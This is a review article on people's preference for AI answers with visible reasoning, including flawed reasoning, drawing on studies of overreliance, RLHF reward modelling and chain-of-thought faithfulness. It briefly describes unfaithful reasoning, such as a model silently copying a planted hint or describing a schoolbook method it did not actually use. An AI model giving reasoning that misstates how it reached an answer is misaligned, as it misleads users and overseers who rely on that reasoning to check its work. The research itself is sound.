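# Preference for visible reasoning even when it is flawed

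## What does it mean to prefer visible reasoning even when it is flawed?

When people compare answers from AI systems, they often favour the one that comes with worked steps, sometimes even when the steps are wrong. Visible reasoning means any steps or justification that a reader sees beside an answer, whatever produced them. Researchers in machine learning and human-computer interaction study this preference partly because it can mislead readers, and partly because developers train AI systems on people's choices between answers.

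Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use a small geometry question that serves well as a test case. What is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm? Suppose a reader sees two answers. Answer A is "30 cm" and nothing else. Answer B runs like this:

1. To get the perimeter we add up the three sides, so we first need the missing one.
2. By the Pythagorean theorem, the hypotenuse squared is 25 + 144 = 169.
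3. The square root of 169 is 13, so the hypotenuse is 13 cm.
4. Adding the sides, 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, so the perimeter is clearly 32 cm.

Answer A is right. Answer B is fine until its last line, where three small numbers that add up to 30 come out as 32. Anyone who picks B has picked the wrong answer, but the pick alone does not reveal what went on in the reader's head. Four separate claims are in play, and people easily run them together:

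1. Liking: people prefer an answer with visible reasoning when the answers are equally good. (For this, B would have to end in 30 cm.)
2. Missing the error: people accept 32 cm because the steps look competent and they never notice the false sum.
3. Backing the error: people notice that 5 + 12 + 13 is not 32 and choose B anyway.
4. Giving up knowledge: people who had already worked out 30 cm drop it after reading B.

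Liking visible reasoning is not a mistake in itself. If both answers say 30 cm, the one with steps lets the reader check it and perhaps learn something. The other three are quite different kinds of failure, and each takes a different experiment to establish.

### What a study would have to measure

To show that people like visible reasoning, researchers must first make the answers equally good. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats, from a direct answer to explicit plans and lists of subproblems. They kept only the 27 of 140 problems that a language model answered correctly in all six. Their 50 participants named a favourite format at the end of the session, which measures a general taste rather than a choice between two particular answers. Steps also make an answer longer, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement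 Learning from Human Feedback*, lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data. A clean test of liking would therefore include a padded answer that is as long as the worked one and reaches the same conclusion but contains no reasoning.

Testing whether visible reasoning makes people miss an error requires comparing groups. Some people see the wrong answer alone, others see it with reasoning, and the difference in acceptance is the effect of the reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used this design in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, too hard for most of them to solve, with four right AI answers and four wrong ones. One group saw only the answers. The right answers matter as much as the wrong ones because a reader who accepts three quarters of both has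 shown a readiness to say yes but no ability to tell right from wrong. Participants judged each answer but did not mark faulty steps, so the study cannot show whether someone who accepted a wrong answer noticed nothing or noticed something odd and let it pass.

Backing the error is the hardest to demonstrate, because the same person has to mark the error and make the choice on the same item. Suppose 40% of one group mark the false sum in answer B, and 60% of another group choose B. The share of people who would do both could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, and adding participants to the two groups would not narrow that range.

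*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the required design. Each of its 800 participants read one AI judgement about a moral scenario, with reasoning that in most cases contained an error planted by the researchers. Participants then reported whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements. The study therefore records error detection and agreement for the same person and the same response. But participants had no second answer to choose, and on moral questions a reader can reasonably reject the argument and share the conclusion. The error reports were also imprecise, since 15.5% of the participants who read reasoning with no planted error still reported one. A stricter version would ask readers to point to the faulty step, as Lim and colleagues did in their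 error-detection task. It would also record whether they think the final answer is wrong, because a reader who notices the addition error in B, corrects the sum to 30 and still rewards B for its useful method has not been misled about the triangle.

To test whether visible reasoning leads people to give up knowledge, researchers need each person's answer both before and after the AI's reasoning appears. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 two-option questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The confidence ratings matter because a correct first answer is weak evidence of knowledge: guessing between two options is right half the time, and people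 in a pretest of these questions averaged 47%. A fair test also needs a condition in which the AI only names an option, because some people will change their answer just because the AI disagrees. One of the four experiments includes such a hint. But conversations also contain persuasive tactics other than reasoning, such as flattery, which Jones and colleagues found to be the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. The difference between the conversation and hint conditions therefore measures the combined effect of everything in the conversation beyond the hint.

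### How a choice becomes a training signal

A reviewer is anyone who judges AI answers, whether as a paid annotator, a study participant or an ordinary user. In a preference comparison, the reviewer sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some developers offer a graded scale. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the developers then reduced to which answer the reviewer preferred.

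Developers use these records in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing the text. They then collect preference comparisons and use them to train a separate reward model, which takes a question and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how good reviewers would find the answer. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

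Scores are numbers and choices are not, so something has to connect them. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the worked answer scores one point higher than the bare one, the formula predicts that reviewers will pick it about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same result as scores of 1 and 0.

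Training uses the formula in reverse, working from choices to scores. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), each item in the data consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each item is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reviewer's choice. If the reward model scores the bare "30 cm" one point above the worked "32 cm" and the reviewer agrees, the penalty is 0.31. If the reviewer picks "32 cm" instead, the penalty is 1.31, and the correction raises the scores of answers like the worked one and lowers the scores of answers like the bare one.

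That item doesn't record why the reviewer chose B. A reviewer who missed the false sum, one who saw it and forgave it, and one who gave up a correct answer of 30 all leave the same entry, "B over A". A psychologist would treat these as three findings, but the reward model cannot distinguish them. Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily into the finished model.

The triangle example probably wouldn't appear in a current preference dataset, or at least wouldn't need to. When a computer can check the answer, developers can build the preference pair automatically by marking the correct answer as preferred, or skip the reward model and reward correctness directly. Developers rely more on human comparisons for questions that a computer can't check, and errors in many of those are much harder to spot than an arithmetic mistake.

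### Sound reasoning and faithful reasoning

"Flawed" can mean unsound or unfaithful. Reasoning is sound if its steps are true and support the conclusion, and faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. The four claims are about soundness, but reasoning can have one property without the other, and this affects what a reader can check.

Barez and colleagues return to the triangle to illustrate this. If the question includes a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The reader sees an addition error, but the hint caused it, so the reasoning is both unsound and unfaithful. If the model had just added incorrectly, the same text would have been unsound but faithful. Reasoning can also be sound but unfaithful. Barez and colleagues cite work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through a sort of internal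 lookup table, but described the correct schoolbook method of carrying digits instead.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that language models can reach correct answers by incorrect procedures. This is the main argument for process reward models, which score each step instead of the whole answer.

A reader can check by hand whether visible reasoning is sound, at least on easy questions, but usually can't check whether it is faithful. Unfaithfulness is sometimes apparent in the text, as when a hypotenuse is 16 in one step and 13 in the next with no correction, but detecting it in other cases requires access to the model's internals.

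The preference also means different things depending on which text the reader sees. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer, shown in full. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace, and Palod and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users what appear to be summaries. A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is fixed. A summary may omit errors in the trace, and a post-hoc explanation may have no connection with the process that led to the answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one model (DeepSeek R1) produced the answers and another (DeepSeek V3) wrote the post-hoc explanations. Participants rated those explanations helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the actual traces, so the ratings did not track faithfulness.

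### Trust, acceptance and choice

Experiments on visible reasoning measure three different quantities. Stated trust is the trust people report on a rating scale. Acceptance is when a reader judges a single answer correct or acts on it. Choice is when a reader picks between two answers.

When Park and colleagues reworded the reasoning to sound confident, the share of participants who reported an error fell from 47.0% to 40.5%, but average stated trust stayed at 2.70 on the seven-point scale. If they had measured only stated trust, they would have found that tone makes no difference. Their explanation draws on older research on automation, which describes trust as a process in which beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour, though any step may not lead to the next.

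Whether explanations appear to mislead people depends on how acceptance of wrong answers is measured. Palod and colleagues found that post-hoc explanations raised the share of wrong answers that participants judged correct from 54.2% to 58.0%, though with about a hundred judgements of wrong answers in each group, this rise could easily be chance. The explanations also lowered what they call false trust, the share of wrong answers among all those that participants judged correct, from 47.3% to 43.9%. False trust fell because acceptance of right answers rose by much more, from 60.4% to 74.0%.

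The gap between accepting an answer and choosing it over another is even larger. A reader who sees only answer B has no warning of an error. A reader who also sees answer A has a reason to add up the sides again, because one answer is 30 and the other is 32. A side-by-side comparison might therefore protect people from errors they would accept in isolation. It can also lead a reviewer to choose an answer they would otherwise reject, because a reviewer who believes neither answer may still have to pick one, and may pick the one that shows some effort. Acceptance rates from single-answer experiments therefore do not convert into win rates in comparisons, or vice versa. Bradley-Terry reward models learn from comparisons, so findings about trust and acceptance, which make up much of the human evidence, apply to them only by inference.

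## Do people like an answer more when it shows its reasoning?

Most people like an answer more when it shows its reasoning, provided they can follow it. The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers have asked people which format they find most helpful, had them rate imaginary thinkers, and inferred preferences from recorded choices between answers. None of these designs includes a control answer padded with something other than reasoning, which a clean test of liking would need.

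### Six ways to show the same answer

Lim and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 answer every problem in six formats. On the triangle question they would look roughly like this:

- Direct answer: the model gives 30 cm, with no prompt to reason.
- Plain steps: the model works from the two legs to the perimeter in one run of text.
- Majority vote: the model solves the problem five times, and the reader sees the reasoning behind the most common answer and how many attempts agreed.
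- Plan: the model first states that it will find the hypotenuse and add the sides, and then does so.
- Subproblems: the model splits the question into smaller ones (how long is the hypotenuse, what do the sides add up to) and answers them in order.
- Template: the model starts from a general recipe for perimeter problems and fills in the numbers.

The 27 problems covered school arithmetic, questions that need facts from several passages, and logic puzzles. Each participant saw three problems of one kind, each in all six formats, in random order. On one problem they picked out the important steps, on another they looked for errors, and on the last they rated their trust. For the error task, the researchers planted a single mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in traces that were otherwise correct. They made 42 of these flawed traces and checked each by hand. At the end,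 participants chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs.

| Format | Votes as most helpful (of 50) | Noticed a planted error | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct traces | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) | Would skip checking (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 96% | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3.32 | 3.66 | 1.84 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 92% | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 4.04 | 4.12 | 2.44 |
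| Majority vote | 0 | 93% | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 3.37 | 3.61 | 2.30 |
| Plan | 13 | 96% | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 3.88 | 3.62 | 2.64 |
| Subproblems | 11 | 92% | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 3.52 | 3.28 | 2.46 |
| Template | 7 | 96% | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 3.54 | 3.08 | 2.48 |

The other five participants saw no difference. The counts for finding the faulty step include only people who had named some step as wrong.

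Lim and colleagues conclude that participants preferred plans and subproblems, while plain steps were better for checking. The evidence for that preference is weaker than this suggests. Plans received 13 votes, and subproblems and plain steps received 11 each. Plans and subproblems lead by 24 to 11 only when the votes for the two formats are combined. Participants also answered eight narrower questions about which format helped them most, and across those they chose plain steps 91 times, plans 87 times and subproblems 83 times.

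Answers to those narrower questions do show one large difference. Asked which format had made them feel most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 participants chose the plan, 15 the subproblems and only 4 the plain steps. But 21 chose plain steps as the format that most clearly showed how the problem was solved, against 11 for the plan.

The preference for some reasoning over none is much better supported. Of the 50 participants, 42 chose a format with visible reasoning and 3 chose the direct answer. But the question favored visible reasoning, because a bare answer gives an evaluator very little to evaluate. Someone who wants a quick answer on a phone might choose differently. The participants were also students from courses that the principal investigator taught. The direct answers can't have been entirely bare, since the researchers planted errors in them and participants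 could mark the faulty step.

Nearly everyone noticed that something was wrong, whatever the format, but the formats differed in how often people could say where. With plain steps, 21 of 22 people found the faulty step, against 12 of 21 with a plan. By an exact test, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap is about 0.004. People did almost as well with subproblems as with plain steps, so structure in general doesn't seem to be the problem. In a plan, the same idea appears first as an intention and again when the model carries it out, which may make an error harder to locate.

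The false alarms are weaker evidence. Lim and colleagues report that subproblems had 2.7 times the false-alarm rate of plain steps, but the counts were 5 of 24 trials and 2 of 26, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four. Their warning that people trust the preferred formats without wanting to verify them also rests on small differences. The plan scored highest on willingness to skip checking, at 2.64, but plain steps scored 2.44, and both scores are on the "would verify" side of the scale's midpoint.

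Structure made it easier to see how the reasoning was organised, but not which parts of it mattered. With the template, 64% of responses identified a point where the reasoning changed direction, the highest share of any format. But participants agreed less about which step was most important with the template than with any other format (0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, compared with 0.30 for plain steps). Lim and colleagues acknowledge that each format came from its own prompt, so length and wording varied along with structure.

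### Effort as a sign of quality

One possible explanation for why people feel surer of an answer that comes with a plan is that they take visible effort as a sign of quality. The best evidence comes from experiments about people. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 13 studies, 11 of them with human participants, on how we judge fast and slow thinkers.

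Each participant read six short descriptions of people who face complex reasoning tasks. Three follow their intuition and spend little time or effort, while the other three reflect deeply and spend a lot of both. For each style, one person is highly accurate, one is very inaccurate, and one has no stated accuracy. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how good each person was at reasoning, how smart the person was, and how far they would follow the person's advice.

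In the first study, the 239 participants rated the deliberate thinker higher than the quick one at every level of accuracy, by between 0.53 and 1.58 standard deviations. (By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.) The preference was strongest when the description left out accuracy, which would make sense if people use effort to guess at accuracy. But participants still preferred the deliberate thinker when they knew that both were nearly always wrong.

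Accuracy mattered more than thinking style. De Neys and Raoelison report a partial eta squared of 0.84 for accuracy and 0.59 for thinking style. This measure is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for. So people gave credit for results, and extra credit for effort.

"Very high accuracy" is vague, so participants may have assumed that the careful person was a bit more accurate. One follow-up therefore gave both styles the same score, either 95% or 5%. Another said that the intuitive person did not need to spend much time, so that speed would look like a skill. Others tested participants in France and India. The preference held in all six follow-ups, though the smallest gap was only 0.26 standard deviations.

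The researchers also offered participants a £1 bonus if a thinker of their choice solved a reasoning problem, and 76.8% chose the accurate deliberate thinker, while 21.6% chose the accurate intuitive one. This rules out that people were only saying what sounded respectable. It doesn't show that they would give up money or accuracy for deliberation, since the choice was free and both thinkers had "very high" accuracy.

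De Neys and Raoelison ran four further studies to test whether the preference itself requires thought, limiting the time for each rating to 12 seconds or about 6. In two of these, participants also had to remember a pattern of crosses while they rated. They still favoured deliberate thinkers at every level of accuracy. In the hardest version, with accuracy unstated, the gap between ratings of deliberate and intuitive thinkers shrank from 2.80 points to 1.89, so about a third of it depended on having time to think. The rest seems to be a snap judgement, which De Neys described to Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, as an intuitive belief that "good thinking should look effortful". In a later study of 241 people, *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers* (Raoelison and De Neys, 2026), participants again rated deliberation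 higher.

### Judging a thinker and judging an answer

The participants in these experiments never saw any reasoning. They read only that somebody reflects deeply, so they had nothing to check. A reader with answer B from the triangle example can check its reasoning by adding 5, 12 and 13. The experiments therefore don't by themselves show that people will rate a worked AI answer higher because it looks effortful.

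Preferring careful people is also fairly sensible, because you can partly predict how someone will handle the next problem from their habits. It may therefore be reasonable to credit a careful colleague whose record you don't know. But a single answer is right or wrong however much work went into it, so it isn't reasonable to credit "32 cm" because three lines of working appear above it.

People may not credit machines for effort. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) cites older experiments in which people rated a poem or a painting more highly when told that it had taken longer to make. But it also cites 2020 work by Efendić and colleagues, in which people thought a slow algorithm was working harder but, because they considered prediction easy for an algorithm, didn't treat that effort as a sign of quality.

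Newer studies of chatbots fit the effort explanation somewhat better. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (2026), some participants took slower replies as a sign that the system was deliberating, but when the delay was 20 seconds, some lost patience or wondered whether their internet connection had failed. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed a habit or a feeling with a chatbot, with or without visible "thinking". Participants described the version without it as less warm and as making minimal effort. But a pause contains no steps, and judging a chatbot's warmth in a conversation about feelings is different from judging the quality of a worked answer.

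A direct test would keep the steps identical and vary only how much effort readers believe went into them. Without such a test, perceived effort remains a plausible reason people like visible reasoning, along with the simpler one that the steps are useful.

### What predicts a choice between two worked answers

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) used existing human votes between pairs of answers. The votes covered 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models, and 80 questions from MT-Bench, a smaller test set. Since the answers generally contained some reasoning, the data can show what kind of reasoning people choose, but not whether they prefer reasoning to none.

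Three language models scored each rationale on 12 attributes, such as grammar, repetition and correctness. The three lead researchers also scored a random sample. Li and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict from these scores which answer people had chosen, and used a method called SHAP to work out how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

Correctness, completeness and plausibility were the main predictors. Two datasets and four sets of scores give eight rankings of the attributes, and correctness is in the top five in all eight, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. Correctness means that all the steps and answers are objectively right, and completeness means that the rationale explains every necessary step. Li and colleagues define plausibility, however, as whether a rationale "sounds right" regardless of truth.

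Answer B from the triangle example would do well on completeness and plausibility and badly on correctness. The rankings don't show whether a reader would prefer it, because they reflect each attribute's importance across the whole dataset, where good rationales tend to be both correct and plausible. They don't isolate rationales that are plausible but wrong. In the researchers' own scores for Chatbot Arena, completeness and plausibility rank above correctness, but in their scores for MT-Bench, correctness ranks first and plausibility is not in the top five.

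The results also show signs of noise. Conciseness is in the top five of five rankings, but people favour it in three and avoid it in two. In two of the MT-Bench rankings, a rationale that stayed consistent with the problem statement was *less* likely to win, which is hard to believe as a real preference. And since these are correlations in existing data, completeness may partly be a proxy for length. Still, the study supports the conclusion that people choosing between worked answers respond to how the reasoning reads as well as to whether it is right.

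### When visible reasoning puts people off

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that people rated the long, unedited traces of reasoning models worst. These traces contain more visible work than any tidy explanation, which suggests that people don't simply reward effort.

The researchers recruited 100 participants and split them into four groups of 25. Everyone saw the same five questions, each asking for a fact about a person's life from a short list of statements. Each question came with the model's answer and one type of reasoning, which depended on the group. One group read raw traces from DeepSeek R1. Another read summaries of those traces by a second model, which was asked to stay under 100 words. A third read post-hoc explanations. The fourth read short traces that a program had assembled from the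 relevant facts, so that every step was verifiably correct.

Participants rated whether they could follow each step without confusion on a scale up to 5. The raw traces scored 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's correct traces 4.84. The raw traces scored 4.58 for frustration, where lower is better, and every other type scored below 2.5. The groups were small, but the raw traces were significantly worse than each alternative on all four measures of interpretability.

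Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small language models on each type of reasoning. The raw traces, though poorly suited to readers, produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. The program's correct traces, which readers rated highest, were among the worst for training.

This counts against the simplest version of the effort explanation, though not decisively. Participants rated how easy the reasoning was to follow, but they weren't asked whether all that work made the answer seem better. A reader could find a trace exhausting and still be impressed by it. No group saw the answer alone, so the study also can't show that a raw trace is worse than no trace.

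The questions were also easy, which may matter a great deal. De Neys and Raoelison expect their own result to reverse on trivial problems such as 5 + 5, where having to deliberate would look like a weakness. *Worth the Wait?* cites research by Kupor and colleagues in which people preferred an amount of thinking that suited the difficulty of the task. By that standard, a page of second-guessing is too much for a question the reader can answer at a glance. A long trace also takes effort to read, whereas participants who rate an imaginary careful thinker are judging effort made by someone else.

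### Which kinds of visible reasoning people like

People seem to like tidied-up reasoning that gives the necessary steps in a sensible order, without false starts, and is short enough to read. Summaries and post-hoc explanations usually fit this description, unlike most raw traces.

It is less clear whether people also want headings, plans and numbered parts. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a format for mathematical problems in which every step lists its goal, premises and result, so that readers can check it without having to remember the other steps. Users rated this format as more useful and easier to use than standard step-by-step reasoning. This suggests that people like added structure, but Lim and colleagues' participants found plain steps easier to understand than plans, subproblems or templates. Schröppel's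 design also lets users click on a step to see what it depends on and correct it if it is wrong, which may account for some of the higher ratings.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Schröppel's steps are self-contained, while a plan makes the reader match each intention with the step that carries it out. People may like structure when it saves them work, but also find a plan reassuring when it doesn't. Lim and colleagues' participants voted for the plan most often, then had far more trouble finding the mistake in it than in plain steps.

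## Does visible reasoning lead people to accept wrong answers?

Visible reasoning can lead people to accept wrong answers, but how much seems to depend on where the reasoning comes from. When a language model writes an explanation to defend a wrong answer, people become somewhat more likely to accept that answer. Researchers often say the same of reasoning traces and their summaries, but the published results don't yet support this. The evidence bears only indirectly on the second claim, that people miss the error, because most of the experiments record whether people accepted a wrong answer but not whether they noticed anything odd first.

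Accepting a wrong AI answer is usually called overreliance, a concern that predates chatbots. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) describe earlier work by Bansal and others in which explanations helped people no more than a plain confidence score and made them more likely to accept wrong predictions. In their own experiment, explanations helped people judge a question-answering system but also often misled them into trusting wrong answers.

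### Accepting more answers and judging them better

Suppose 100 people see the right answer to the triangle question, "30 cm", and another 100 see the wrong one, "32 cm". Without any steps, 60 people in each group accept the answer. If adding steps to both answers raises acceptance to 75 in each group, the steps have made people more willing to accept an answer but no better at telling right from wrong. If instead 75 accept the right answer and 45 accept the wrong one, people accept answers as often as before but judge them much better. The simplest measure of discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, is the gap between the two acceptance rates. That gap is zero in the first case and 30 points in the second.

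Palod and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two effects. They assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the AI's answers. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, the third a summary of it in under 250 words, and the fourth a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct. The fifth saw a case for and a case against each answer. The eight exam problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so a participant who accepted them all would earn only half the bonus.

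The researchers report precision and recall for each group. Recall is the share of right answers that participants accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because there were as many wrong answers as right ones, these two numbers also determine how often people accepted wrong answers. The group with reasoning traces had a recall of 76.0% and a precision of 57.9%, so for every 100 right and 100 wrong answers:

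1. Participants accept 76 of the right answers.
2. Those 76 are 57.9% of everything they accept, so they accept 76 / 0.579 = 131 answers in total.
3. The remaining 55 must be wrong answers, so they accept 55% of the wrong answers.

As a formula:

wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the group that saw only answers, this gives 60.9 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%. Palod and colleagues also publish the acceptance rates directly, which allows a check:

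| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, from precision and recall | Gap (points) | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.4% | 6.2 | 57.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 55.3% | 21.0 | 64.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 15.0 | 58.5% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.5% | 16.0 | 66.0% |
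| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 57.3% |

The gap is calculated from the published acceptance rates. The two columns for wrong answers differ by about a point, probably because the calculation of precision and recall left out one participant from each of four of the five groups. If it did, both sets of numbers fit whole counts of judgements.

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" and claim that both increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their own numbers don't support this claim for traces. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, while acceptance of wrong answers fell by 0.2 points on the published rates or rose by 1.9 on the recalculated ones. If we take these numbers at face value, traces were informative, because people who read them told right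 answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read both sides, and much better than people who saw no reasoning.

The claim fits the one-sided explanations a little better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. But they raised acceptance of right answers by much more, so people still got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues also write that only the for-and-against format led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the bare answer did. But people who saw summaries also accepted more right answers (66.0% against 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% against 54.2%). False trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) was highest in the group that saw no reasoning, although Palod and colleagues say that traces and explanations increased it. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people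 who know little about the subject can't tell right answers from wrong ones when they see only the answer. That seems plausible, but it implies that seeing the reasoning helped people tell them apart.

### How much can 125 people show?

These results don't show that reasoning traces are safe, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Even if we treat those judgements as independent, the true effect of a trace on acceptance of wrong answers could be anywhere from a 14-point drop to a 14-point rise. The improvement in discrimination is also uncertain. The gap widened by about 15 points with traces, but the margin of error is roughly 19 points.

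The judgements aren't independent either. Each participant judged four wrong answers, and some people are more trusting than others. Four of the eight problems were also the same for everybody, and two of those had wrong answers, so half of all the judgements of wrong answers concern just two problems. If the trace for one of those looked especially convincing or especially muddled, it would have shifted the result for the whole group.

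A study would need about 2,400 judgements of wrong answers in each group to reliably detect a rise of 4 points. If each person judged four wrong answers, that would take about 600 people per group instead of 25.

### Readers who know the subject and readers who don't

Before they saw the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might be able to solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Those who claimed to know it also had to give their own answer first. The share of correct judgements then varied a good deal:

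| What participants saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Explanation in favour | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| For and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best when they saw no reasoning, presumably because they could compare the AI's answer with their own. Everyone else did slightly worse than chance without reasoning and better with any kind of reasoning, perhaps because it gave them at least some basis for judging an answer they couldn't work out themselves.

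But I-know-it judgements were rare. The 61.5% and 76.9% in that column match 8 and 10 correct judgements out of 13, so a handful of different judgements could reverse the order of the formats. Palod and colleagues recommend the for-and-against format for people who are unsure of themselves, which fits the middle column. But among people who could not solve the problem at all, those with reasoning traces were slightly more accurate and had slightly lower false trust (43.9% against 45.9%).

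One possible reason a trace helps someone who can't follow the mathematics is that when a model has trouble with a problem, its trace contains restarts and second thoughts, which a reader can notice without understanding the integral. Palod and colleagues didn't test this. They suspect instead that the familiar language of problem-solving leads people to assume the answer must be correct.

One result does fit the suspicion that visible reasoning leads people to accept wrong answers. Participants were more trusting and less accurate when they said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. In those cases they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they said the trace had not helped. However, they rated the trace after judging the answer. People who have just accepted an answer may well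 see its reasoning as helpful, so the acceptance could have caused the rating rather than the reverse.

### The case for and the case against

For the two-sided format, Palod and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 for reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect, with up to 250 words for each. The model got the same instructions whether the answer was right or wrong.

The published example is an integral that the AI had solved correctly. The case in favour uses a standard symmetry argument to reach the answer. The case against is mostly a list of possible slips, such as forgetting a factor of one half or getting a sign wrong, and it identifies no actual mistake. Readers who know the subject may find the list rather empty, but others have no easy way to tell a hypothetical objection from a real one.

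Participants nevertheless seem to have done well with the two-sided explanation. They accepted 57.3% of answers, the same as with no reasoning, whereas the one-sided explanation raised this to 66.0%. Their acceptance rate was 11 points lower for wrong answers and 6 points lower for right ones than with the one-sided explanation. They were also more accurate when they found the two-sided explanation helpful than when they didn't (64.0% against 50.9%), the reverse of the pattern for traces.

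This is promising but not established. With groups of this size, a difference of 11 points on wrong answers would arise by chance about one time in nine. The format also presents two 250-word cases instead of one, so it differs from the one-sided explanation in length as well as balance.

### Explanations that defend a wrong answer

The best evidence that an explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer comes from a larger experiment on trivia. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight two-option questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. A typical question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so most participants would not know the answers.

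Theta was right on half of the questions. Its response came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources once, in random order, with no feedback on who had been right. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. For the responses without an explanation, they kept only the first sentence. The wrong explanations were therefore arguments for a conclusion the researchers had picked in advance, rather than failed attempts to solve the problem.

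| What Theta gave | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The negative gaps follow from the choice of questions. If most people have the wrong hunch, they will tend to agree with Theta when it is wrong.

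Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points without links, which could be due to chance, and by 8.7 points with links. Averaged over both conditions, agreement with wrong answers rose from 73.2% to 79.9%, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p is about 0.006 if we treat the judgements as independent). Agreement with right answers rose by a similar amount, from 70.3% to 79.1%, so people agreed more often but became hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is much closer to the pattern that Palod and colleagues describe in their abstract than anything in their own data on traces.

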